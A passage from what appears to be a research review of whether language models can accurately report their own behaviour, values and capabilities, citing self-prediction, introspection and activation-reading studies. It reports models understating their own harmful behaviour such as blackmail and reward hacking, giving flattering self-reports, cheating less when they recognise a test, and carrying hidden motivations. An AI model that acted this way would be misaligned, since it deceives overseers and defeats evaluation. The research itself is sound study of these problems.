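| Passing the customer to a human (τ²-bench) | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die (agentic misalignment) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
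| All nine | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar used separate conditions to choose their prompts, wrote down 13 predictions, and then scored the test conditions once. Nine predictions were exactly right, and a tenth was partly right.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Models' answers to a direct question revealed almost nothing about which situations would bring out a behaviour in them, scoring 0.04. Their answers to the same question about AI agents in general scored 0.16. Showing models their own measured rates on other conditions raised their score to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 with the same records. Claude might simply be a better forecaster, so Blandfort and Pawar also had the six smaller models read one another's records. These models predicted their own behaviour no better than one another's (0.24 and 0.25).

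When the question included the exact test items, the self-prediction score rose further, to 0.24. With the same items, asking about AI agents in general gave a score of 0.28. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the question about the model itself, so any advantage of asking a model about itself is very small.

Other models' answers were at least as informative. Blandfort and Pawar took the predictions that the other models had made about themselves, averaged them, and used the average to predict the model under test. This reached 0.35. The comparison favours the group somewhat, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A more even comparison takes one model's answers at a time and checks whose behaviour they match. On average, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour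 of the model that gave them and 0.25 with another model's, a self-advantage of only 0.02. (The first figure is slightly above 0.24 because this analysis skips constant answers.)

One result suggests a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' measured rates could explain, item-based self-predictions still correlated with behaviour at 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy. But a model could also get this score without self-knowledge, by responding to some feature of a question that affects AI models generally but that this group's average doesn't capture.

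Behaviour is hard to predict even from other behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from each description, then ran the model under test on them. The rates measured on these scenarios correlated with those on the real test items at only 0.14 on average, though agentic misalignment was an exception at 0.56. Models seem to react to details that a short description leaves out, so it may often be impossible to answer a direct question about their behaviour accurately.

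Blandfort and Pawar found that the stronger models described themselves about as accurately as the smaller ones on the four evaluations where every model's behaviour varied enough for the comparison. The stronger models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, and their item-based self-predictions scored 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models. Where reasoning helped the stronger models predict their own behaviour, it also helped them predict other models' behaviour.

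That is weak evidence that scale makes no difference. Across the twelve entries, MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.48 with the accuracy of direct self-reports, which could be chance or a real trend with so few entries. The comparison also pools capability with three kinds of behaviour, so it can't show whether self-knowledge improves faster for capability or for behaviour. Developers have since released stronger models.

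### Capability against the other eight

When models could see the test items, self-prediction scored 0.43 on capability and averaged 0.21 on the eight behaviours. When they had only a description, it scored 0.06 on capability and averaged 0.04 on the behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar do not report the behaviour averages, which are simple means of their published scores, uncorrected for noise ceilings.

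Models thus predicted their capabilities almost no better than their behaviour until they saw the questions, and the advantage they then had depends on the behaviour and the prompt. The items in the four agent evaluations show only the start of a long interaction, so a model has to predict the rest. Self-prediction averaged 0.14 on these evaluations and 0.28 on the other four behaviours. It reached 0.37 on sycophancy, which uses the same questions as the capability test. When the prompt asked about AI agents in general, capability scored 0.40, sycophancy 0.43 and reward hacking 0.38, so capability's lead over these two behaviours disappeared.

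Two other methods reverse the order, with models scoring lower on capability than on the behaviours. In one, models saw items from two conditions and chose the one where the behaviour (or a correct answer) was more likely. They scored 0.09 on capability and averaged about 0.23 on the behaviours. In the other, models saw their own past results, and the figures were 0.10 and 0.18. The 0.43 therefore comes from only one method, though that method gives a model the most information about each question.

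Chance may also play a part. For a single model, a correlation near 0.4 across 23 subjects has a standard error of almost 0.2. The airline evaluations have only seven test conditions each, so the standard error is about 0.4. Averaging over the entries reduces these errors, but less than it would if the entries had faced different questions.

Even if the lead is real, it isn't evidence of better self-knowledge. Other models' measured scores predicted a model's capability at 0.83, almost twice as well as the model's own predictions did. The model-specific share for capability is about 0.04, so other models' results come within about 2% of the noise ceiling. The same subjects are hard for different models, which leaves very little for self-knowledge to explain.

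The answers fit this account. On capability, a model's item-based predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with its own results and 0.40 with other models' results. In an earlier round, Blandfort and Pawar gave the six smaller models only descriptions of the subjects and asked each model about all six by name. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.16 with their own results and 0.15 with those of the other five. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's results better than Llama did.

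When the models could see the questions, their estimates of their own results looked much better (0.41) than their estimates of other models' results (0.21). But when a model estimated another model's results, its estimates matched its own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question probably starts the process of answering it, and how that goes affects the estimate whichever model the prompt names. If so, the model is using information about itself, but it doesn't seem to recognise that. The large advantage models had in estimating their own capabilities in this earlier round also shrank to 0.03 on the final test.

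Behaviour leaves more room for self-knowledge. The model-specific share is about 0.10 for reward hacking, but 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and up to 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. At 0.97, other models' rates predict a model's behaviour at only about 17% of the noise ceiling. Self-knowledge should be easiest to detect there, yet item-based self-prediction reached 0.11. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could contribute, because a model may be unable to report some of its stable habits.

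Other models' measured rates predicted capability at 0.83 and the eight behaviours at an average of 0.46. Self-prediction from the items reached 0.43 for capability and 0.21 for behaviour, or 52% and 46% of those figures. By this rough measure, most of the gap between 0.43 and 0.21 arises because capability is easier to predict than behaviour, whoever is predicting. When models can see the questions, their reports about behaviour are therefore less accurate than their reports about capability, but not clearly less specific to the model, since neither kind of report is very specific.

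Predictability doesn't explain every case. Reward hacking can be predicted from other models' rates at least as well as capability can, with a score of 0.89, but models' predictions of their own reward hacking scored only 0.29. This may be partly because a model has to say something unflattering about itself to be accurate.

### A shift towards flattering answers

Models answer differently when asked about themselves instead of about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, rates predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" (confidence interval 11 to 19 points). When the model could see the test items, they were 9 points lower. On capability, asking about "you" raised the predicted rate by 7 points with a description and by 2 points with the test items.

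Predicted capability did not fall, so "you" was not simply pushing every answer towards zero. Naming the model had almost no effect on DiscrimEval, where the score is the difference in how two groups are treated and neither direction makes the model look better.

A flattering shift can still leave models underconfident. Given only a description of MMLU, they underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points and that of AI agents in general by 15. After seeing the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points, a much smaller overestimate than on coding tasks.

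Direct self-reports of harmful behaviour were too low on all six evaluations, with gaps of 42 points on PropensityBench, 34 on MASK and 33 on agentic misalignment. Most models' answers about AI agents in general were also too low on these three, by 35, 19 and 17 points on average, respectively. But on reward hacking, self-reports were only 2 points too low, and answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

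Over all nine evaluations, switching from self-reports to the general question cut the average bias from −19 to −7 points but left the typical error about the same size (25 points for self-reports and 27 for the general question). Much of the improvement in bias therefore comes from overestimates offsetting underestimates. The general question is still better for a developer who wants to know where harmful behaviour is most likely, because it ranked the conditions at least as well and models were less likely to deny the problem when asked it.

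Models usually seem to answer a question about "you" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and a question about AI assistants with an estimate of how often something happens. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question for the six smaller models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI assistants. The difference between a model's two answers didn't help predict how its behaviour differed from other models', so the policy statements carried no detectable extra information about that model.

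Explaining what the test measured made the denials worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt defined it as picking a wrong answer for points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. A similar explanation slightly improved the correlation for capability, by 0.07.

Models might know their true rates and decline to state them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a list experiment, a survey technique for sensitive subjects. The model sees a list of behaviours and says only how many of them it would do, once with the sensitive behaviour on the list and once without. If the average count is 1.8 without it and 2.1 with it, the implied rate is 30%, though the model never says which behaviours it would do. Across four evaluations and the six smaller models, the implied rates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour.

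One unusual prompt, which used slang and remarked that models do this sort of thing all the time, got past the denials. With this prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's answers about PropensityBench correlated at about 0.47 with its behaviour. The prompt did not work reliably on the other models. Withholding may therefore explain a few cases, but removing it did not generally reveal accurate self-knowledge.

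Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in writing beforehand that self-reports would understate behaviour. They added the comparison between "you" and AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so the 15-point figure is more exploratory. The shift is, however, in the same direction for all six harmful behaviours.

### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know how they behave, a developer could measure their behaviour and train them on the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and Anthropic's yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. A "yes" expresses the behaviour in some questions, and a "no" does in others. If a model expresses a wish for power in 70% of the questions where that means saying yes, but only 40% of those where it means saying no, the 30-point difference reflects a habit of saying yes. This habit varies between models much more than overall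 agreement does.

The training prompts showed the model example questions and asked how often it would say yes to similar ones. The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured for that model. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured gaps for 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
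|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models learned to predict the gap better, but the training also changed the gap. A model uses the same internal numbers to describe its behaviour and to produce it, so adjusting them for one purpose can affect the other. The clearest case is Qwen, whose predictions after training fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama partly describes the model it used to be, though its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour than with its old behaviour.

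A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again. If *M*₀ is the original model and *M*ₖ is the model after round *k*, the procedure is

*M*ₖ₊₁ = finetune(*M*₀, behaviour(*M*ₖ)).

The record is up to date only if another round does not change the behaviour. Gemma came close to this after one round, but Blandfort and Pawar did not test whether Llama would reach it after repeated rounds. The problem may be smaller for capabilities. For example, Hathidara's agents solved about as many household tasks after learning to predict their success as they had before.

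The new self-knowledge was also narrow, as none of the four models improved consistently on capability or sycophancy. On DiscrimEval, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41, but predictions of its behaviour from other models' rates also improved by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining 0.29 may be specific to Gemma. The corresponding gain for the other three models was between 0.07 and 0.14.

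Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Learning to predict one response evidently doesn't teach a model how it tends to act, although models can learn to report behaviour that researchers implant.

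### Models that never misbehave or that suspect a test

Blandfort and Pawar left out nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never misbehaved under any test condition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, took no misaligned action in the agentic misalignment scenarios, in 480 runs at each reasoning setting. A prediction of 0% would have been accurate for these models, but a correlation can't capture that kind of accuracy, and the average bias excludes these cases too. The reported understatement therefore applies to models that misbehave at least sometimes, and may be too pessimistic for the safest ones.

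The model-specific share also depends on which models are included. If all twelve entries were slightly different versions of one model, other models' rates would predict behaviour very well and the share would be close to zero, even for strange behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar avoided the most obvious form of this problem by never using a model at one reasoning setting to predict the same model at the other. The order of the evaluations at the two ends of the scale was stable between the early and final conditions, but the exact shares could change with a different group of models.

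Test awareness is harder to allow for, because it can change the behaviour used as the standard. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

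Considering the possibility sometimes changes what a model does. In tentative tests reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

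Suppose Fable 5.2 predicted a cheating rate of 34%. The prediction would be right without the added line and 27 points too high with it. A prediction of 7% would look accurate on tests that are easy to recognise but would badly understate cheating elsewhere. This problem affects capability scores less, because recognising a test doesn't give a model the answer to a hard question, although the model could still fail on purpose.

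Anthropic's figures do not establish how large the effect is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company found test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but barely estimated how this changed the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this model, and they acknowledge that their controls can't detect test awareness, so some of the perfect records they left out might belong to models that recognised a test.

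### Whether another benchmark confirms the comparison

No other group appears to have published a reply to Blandfort and Pawar or repeated their experiment. The closest thing to a second comparison is *AwarenessBench*, in which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including several kinds of self-knowledge. To test how well the models knew their own capabilities, they gave them 453 very hard questions and asked how confident the models were in their answers. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the model knew how to solve the problem, yes or no, and compared its reply with whether it had answered correctly. A high yes-or-no score doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge, because a model that solves 20% of the questions can score 80% by always saying no.

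Their tests of self-description have no such check against behaviour. One has the model rate itself on 18 statements from a questionnaire about people's awareness of their own thinking, and counts higher ratings as evidence of greater ability. Another measures only how stable an answer is. It asks the model the same question ten times, such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is, then squares each answer's share of the total and adds the squares. If a model says vanilla seven times and chocolate three times, it scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

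Li, Xu and colleagues found that this consistency tended to be lower in models with higher overall scores, whereas most of the other abilities rose together. Higher-scoring models might have less stable preferences, or they might only vary their answers to trivial questions more. Researchers could make the ice cream question a test of self-knowledge by first asking the model to predict how often it would name each flavour.

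## Where a model's statements about itself come from

Blandfort and Pawar measured how accurate models' self-reports are, but not how models arrive at them. A model could draw on what it has read about AI systems, on a description of itself that its developer trained into it, on rehearsing its own response, or on information in its activations. One answer can mix several of these sources, and each provides different information. For example, a model can learn from reading about AI that long multiplication is hard for language models, but it can't learn that way about an unusual preference of its own that nobody has written about.

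### Text about AI systems

A model's training text includes research papers, news and fiction about AI. The model can learn from these that language models make mistakes with long numbers and tend to agree with users, and it can repeat this when someone asks about its own habits. The text also contains many examples of people describing their thoughts. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such examples teach models how to sound introspective, whether or not they are.

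Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself, which fits the idea that a model's statements about itself come from general knowledge about AI. Such knowledge is more useful for predicting capabilities, because different models mostly do badly on the same subjects. It helps little with behaviour that varies a lot between models, such as breaking the airline's rules.

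The text about AI that a model learns from is also out of date, because it describes earlier and usually weaker models. This might be why models that saw only a description of MMLU underestimated their own accuracy, and underestimated the accuracy of AI agents in general even more. It doesn't explain their overconfidence on coding tasks, since reading about weaker models should, if anything, make their predictions too low.

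### Descriptions that developers train in

Developers also decide how a model should describe itself. Anthropic's page *Alignment* lists developing and implementing an ideal persona for Claude among the team's tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles for their models, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A developer can use such a document to teach a model what to say about itself, to reward conduct that fits it, or both.

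Such a self-description can be correct without the model having examined anything. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to. Lindsey's test is whether the statement depends on what it describes, so that the model would say something different if the facts were different. A recited description fails this test because it would stay the same even if later training changed the model's behavior.

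If a developer uses the same document to train both how a model describes itself and how it behaves, the descriptions will tend to match the behavior. But anyone who had read the document could describe the model equally well, so asking the model adds little information.

A model's description of itself can also shape its behaviour directly. A model that has learned to say "I tell users when I am unsure" may follow this as a rule when it writes, which helps make the description true. The evidence that this happens reliably is weak. When Mahajan and colleagues put models' stated rankings of values into their instructions, the models' choices often matched the rankings less closely. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Qwen2.5 72B to report its measured behaviour, its behaviour moved away from the reports. However, both experiments used bare rankings or rates. A long account of a character, with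 reasons for its priorities, might guide a model better in situations the account doesn't mention.

Capabilities are different, because a model doesn't get better at multiplication by describing itself as good at it. A pessimistic description can become true, though, if it leads the model to decline tasks it could have done. Training a model to describe itself could therefore make its reports about values more accurate than its reports about capabilities, but only for values that the developer chose and successfully trained. This training may also explain why models tend to answer questions about their own misbehaviour with a policy ("I would not") when an estimate would be more informative.

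### Rehearsing the response

A model might also predict its behaviour by working out internally what it would do and then reporting some property of the result. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, call this self-simulation. They showed a model a prompt and asked it about the response it would give, such as what the response's second character would be or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then gave it the prompt by itself and compared its actual response with its prediction.

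Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. GPT-4o could have improved just by learning general facts about its habits. To test whether a model has privileged access to information about itself, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared their predictions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

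In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's responses, without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself followed the new behaviour. We would expect this if the model works out each response afresh, since a fixed description from its earlier training would be out of date.

The models succeeded only on simple tasks. They failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, and struggled with some short ones, including the third word of a response. The training also didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with a copy of the same model. Blandfort and Pawar later found a similar limit. Training Llama to predict its next response barely improved its reports about how it tends to behave.

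Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model can predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models differ. GPT-4o and Llama have different training text and designs, so they might generalise differently from the same examples. A fairer comparison would use two nearly identical models.

They tested 21 open models without any fine-tuning. For pairs of sentences that differed in one feature and of which only one was grammatical, they calculated how strongly each model favoured one sentence over the other:

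Δdirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2),

where *P* is the probability that the model would produce the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer, which gave a second number, Δasked. If models can consult their own knowledge of language, a model's Δasked should follow its own Δdirect more closely than it follows the Δdirect of a very similar model.

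Song and colleagues calculated this match for every pair of models, including each model with itself. In simplified form, they fitted

match(*A*, *B*) = *a* + *b* · similarity(*A*, *B*) + *c* · same(*A*, *B*),

where same(*A*, *B*) is 1 if *A* and *B* are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make *c* positive. They found that similar models matched better but that being the same model added nothing. Some of the models were twins that differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training, and a model's answers fitted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Testing the models on predicting the next word of a text gave no evidence of privileged access either.

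This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different things. A model can correctly judge which of two sentences is better English without considering which it would be more likely to write. The models did well on both measures, although the two measures agreed only weakly. But the objection about similarity still applies to the 17-point advantage. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design, knowledge specific to each model added little to what the other could learn from the same record.

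Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found some advantage without fine-tuning, in a test closer to values. They generated ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and had each model reason through each dilemma ten times to estimate how likely it was to choose each action. They also asked the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. For comparison, they had it answer the dilemma itself without reasoning, which they call its gut response.

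They scored the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is 0 when the predicted probabilities *q* equal the actual probabilities *p* and grows as the two differ more. Suppose a model chooses action A in 80% of its reasoned answers and 30% of its gut responses, and predicts that it will choose A 70% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence from the reasoned answers is about 0.53 for the gut responses and 0.03 for the prediction, so the prediction contains information about the reasoned choice that the gut responses lack.

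For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the gut responses were. Across the benchmark, which also included predicting words and recognising the question behind a response, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Unlike Song and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for similarity between models. The gain over gut responses may not reflect self-knowledge either. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the prompt, and Naphade and colleagues suspect that this leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, asking for a prediction may simply improve the quick answer, making it more likely to match the reasoned choice.

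Rehearsing a response should help a model predict its behaviour more than its capability. A model that correctly rehearses giving in to a user has predicted its behaviour, but correctly rehearsing an answer to a physics question doesn't show whether the answer is right. Ackerman's finding that few models could anticipate their own answers suggests that most didn't have this advantage in practice. Rehearsal is also of limited use for tasks that take dozens of steps, because each step depends on how a tool or person responds.

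### Reading internal activity

A model might also have some access to its own activations. Researchers can't easily check a claim like "I was thinking about bread", because they don't know what the model was thinking about. Lindsey's solution was to put a known concept there, a method called concept injection. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations of a Claude model on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. If *v* is the resulting list of numbers and *h* is the model's activation at some layer, the injection replaces *h* with

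*h* + *s* · *v*,

where *s* sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To count as a success, the model had to say that it noticed an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then identify the concept correctly. This rules out a model that writes about bread, reads what it has written and concludes that bread was on its mind.

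Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and the publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just biasing it towards "yes". In other trials, the model denied noticing anything even though the concept appeared in its answer. With "ocean" injected, for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

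In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the word's concept into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a real report of an intention should. But its claim to have intended the word was false, because the model had not chosen it.

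*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B, an open model, detects injections. The model answers "no" by default. Components in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance by suppressing the later components that produce this answer. Largely separate parts of the model name the concept. The model detected some injections in both their original and reversed directions, which wouldn't happen if an injection worked only by pushing the model towards "yes".

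Only large differences between the models in the table mean much, because the Gemma figures come from different injection strengths and Lindsey used other concepts and settings.

| Model | Reports an injection that is there | Reports one that isn't | Names the concept too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 0% | about 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | about 40% | 42% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B assistant | 11% | 0% | 5% |
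| Gemma 3 27B assistant, refusals removed | 64% | 7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% | 3% |

Gemma without assistant training claimed to notice an injected thought about as often when there was none as when there was one. It had learned how people talk about their thoughts, but its reports had no connection to its activations. In OLMo, another open model, training on preferred and rejected answers created that connection, while training only on good examples did not.

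Some training may also suppress true reports. When the researchers removed refusals by deleting the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection of disturbances rose from 11% to 64%. They suggest that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and that this denial blocks reports the model could otherwise make. Fine-tuning models to affirm that they have thoughts also raised detection. However, removing refusals led to a false-alarm rate of 7%, which would be a serious problem if real disturbances were rare.

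*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. It detected 61% of injected concepts but rarely named them. It named them less often than it mentioned them when the injection simply steered what it wrote. Another vision-language model had more balanced results. It correctly identified up to 38% of 50 concepts as thoughts rather than things it had seen in the image, and it raised three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

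Singh and colleagues accept that noticing an injection requires access to internal states, but they doubt that it shows a model monitoring those states. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. A simple detector that responds whenever activations are unusually large would also catch many injections, without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

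The researchers also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict measurements taken from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the measurements as well as the models did. When they removed the connection between the measurement and the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

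Models detect injections far more reliably when they are trained directly to do so. To check its measurements, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a model trained this way, which distinguishes new injections from trials without one almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues did not count such models as evidence of a general ability, because the training may have given them a special-purpose detector.

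When a model answers a question about its capabilities, it could draw on its uncertainty about an answer. Ackerman's Delegate Game suggests that models can do this to some extent. To report its values in a similar way, a model would need an internal state that reflects those values and is active while it answers questions about itself. Experiments on implanted behaviours suggest that such a state can exist. Bozoukov and colleagues, for example, added one fixed vector to models' activations, which made the models both take risks and describe themselves as risk-seeking. But nobody has shown that models find such a state by themselves.

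### Translating activity into text

Developers can also get at this information by building a tool that reads the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two more copies of the model. The first copy turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that this training doesn't explicitly reward the texts for being faithful, but they found that the texts became more informative as training went on.

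These tools have found things that models left out of their statements. On 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, the texts suggested that Claude recognised it was being evaluated, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned suspecting that it was being evaluated.

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the method and in under 3% without it. The success rate was low, but the auditor had to find the motivation that connected the habits, and Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never reported the connecting motivation in a similar test.

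The texts can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation. A reader can catch that error by checking the conversation, but an invented motive would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many texts and tries to confirm them with other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations into text are proving practical and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but that they are too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

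A description from one of these tools is not a self-report, even though a copy of the model writes it. It can show that the activations contain information that the model's own answers leave out. But each description covers one moment in one conversation, so a developer would have to combine many to learn how the model usually behaves.

### Why self-knowledge of values might lag

Training may give a model much more information about its capabilities than about its values. A program passes or fails its tests, and a model could learn from repeated failures that it is bad at a kind of task. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model that receives a lot of negative feedback on three-digit multiplication could conclude that it is bad at multiplication. This wouldn't be introspection by their definition, because any other model with the same data could draw the same conclusion about it,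 but the self-report would be accurate. A statement like "I value honesty over kindness" is rarely checked this way. Raters can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but they usually don't compare it with thousands of the model's choices. Training could then reward attractive self-descriptions whether or not they are true, which fits the flattering shift that Blandfort and Pawar found.

Another argument is that a model may need more computation to report its values than its capabilities. Its uncertainty about an answer may be present in its activations while it reads the question. But how often it gives in to users is a rate across many conversations, so the model would need a stored summary of its behaviour or would have to work through many cases and average them.

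Even fairly good rehearsals can give poor averages. Suppose that a model predicts with 70% accuracy whether it will give in on a particular question, and errs equally often in both directions. If the true rate is *r*, it will on average predict a rate of

0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*.

The model will predict 34% for a situation with a true rate of 10%, and 46% for one with a true rate of 40%. The true rates differ by 30 points, but the predictions differ by only 12. With 20 questions per situation, chance alone will typically move each prediction by about 10 points. A model could therefore be right about most individual cases and still often misjudge which situation is worse.

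### Why it might not

The same calculation applies to capabilities when the question is about a success rate. Researchers usually ask whether a model will solve one particular task, but they ask about values across many situations, so some of the apparent lag may come from this difference in the questions. When Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates in both cases and showed models the test items, the scores for capability and sycophancy were fairly close.

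The argument from training is also weaker than it looks. Rewarding a model for correct programs makes it better at programming, but doesn't directly train it to predict which programs will work. Models trained this way are still overconfident, and Hathidara had to reward accurate confidence explicitly to reduce the problem. Ordinary training may therefore leave both kinds of self-knowledge untrained.

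Some tendencies are also stored in a form that a model can report. For example, Plunkett and colleagues implanted preferences in models, which could then state the weights of those preferences moderately well. Training a model to describe its own character can also make its self-reports more accurate, if the developer has succeeded in giving it that character.

The arguments for a lag are therefore most convincing for values that nobody planned. Neither text about other models nor the developer's description mentions them, and a model would have to work through many varied situations to discover them. Its activations might contain a usable trace, but the model is unlikely to learn to report it unless training rewards accurate reports. But if a developer described certain values and trained them successfully, the model could state those values correctly while still misjudging which programs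 it can write.

### People

People are poor judges of both their motives and their abilities, so they don't clearly show the same lag. Singh and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* as evidence that people often make up explanations of their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses in 2014 and found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their performance. The correlation was higher for specific skills than for broad ones. The two results are hard to compare, because shoppers who were wrong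 about why they chose a pair of stockings might still have been right about what they generally like. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. They concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about why people act as they do. A language model may similarly rely on common beliefs about AI.

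## Whether a model must know its own values to build a successor

A model that relies on common beliefs about AI to describe itself may pass on its mistakes when it helps to build another model. AI systems can already do much of this work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could. The system trained a small model from scratch without further guidance and improved it when asked. The new model was far weaker than its builder, and it is unclear whether AI can create a more capable successor by itself. But companies are working towards this, and Conitzer thinks AI already speeds up the process a great deal while people handle the remaining steps.

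### The successor alignment problem

elifland and niplav, in *Successor alignment*, define the successor alignment problem as the one AIs must solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned to them. The problem is much the same when the intended goals are those of the people who gave the builder the job.

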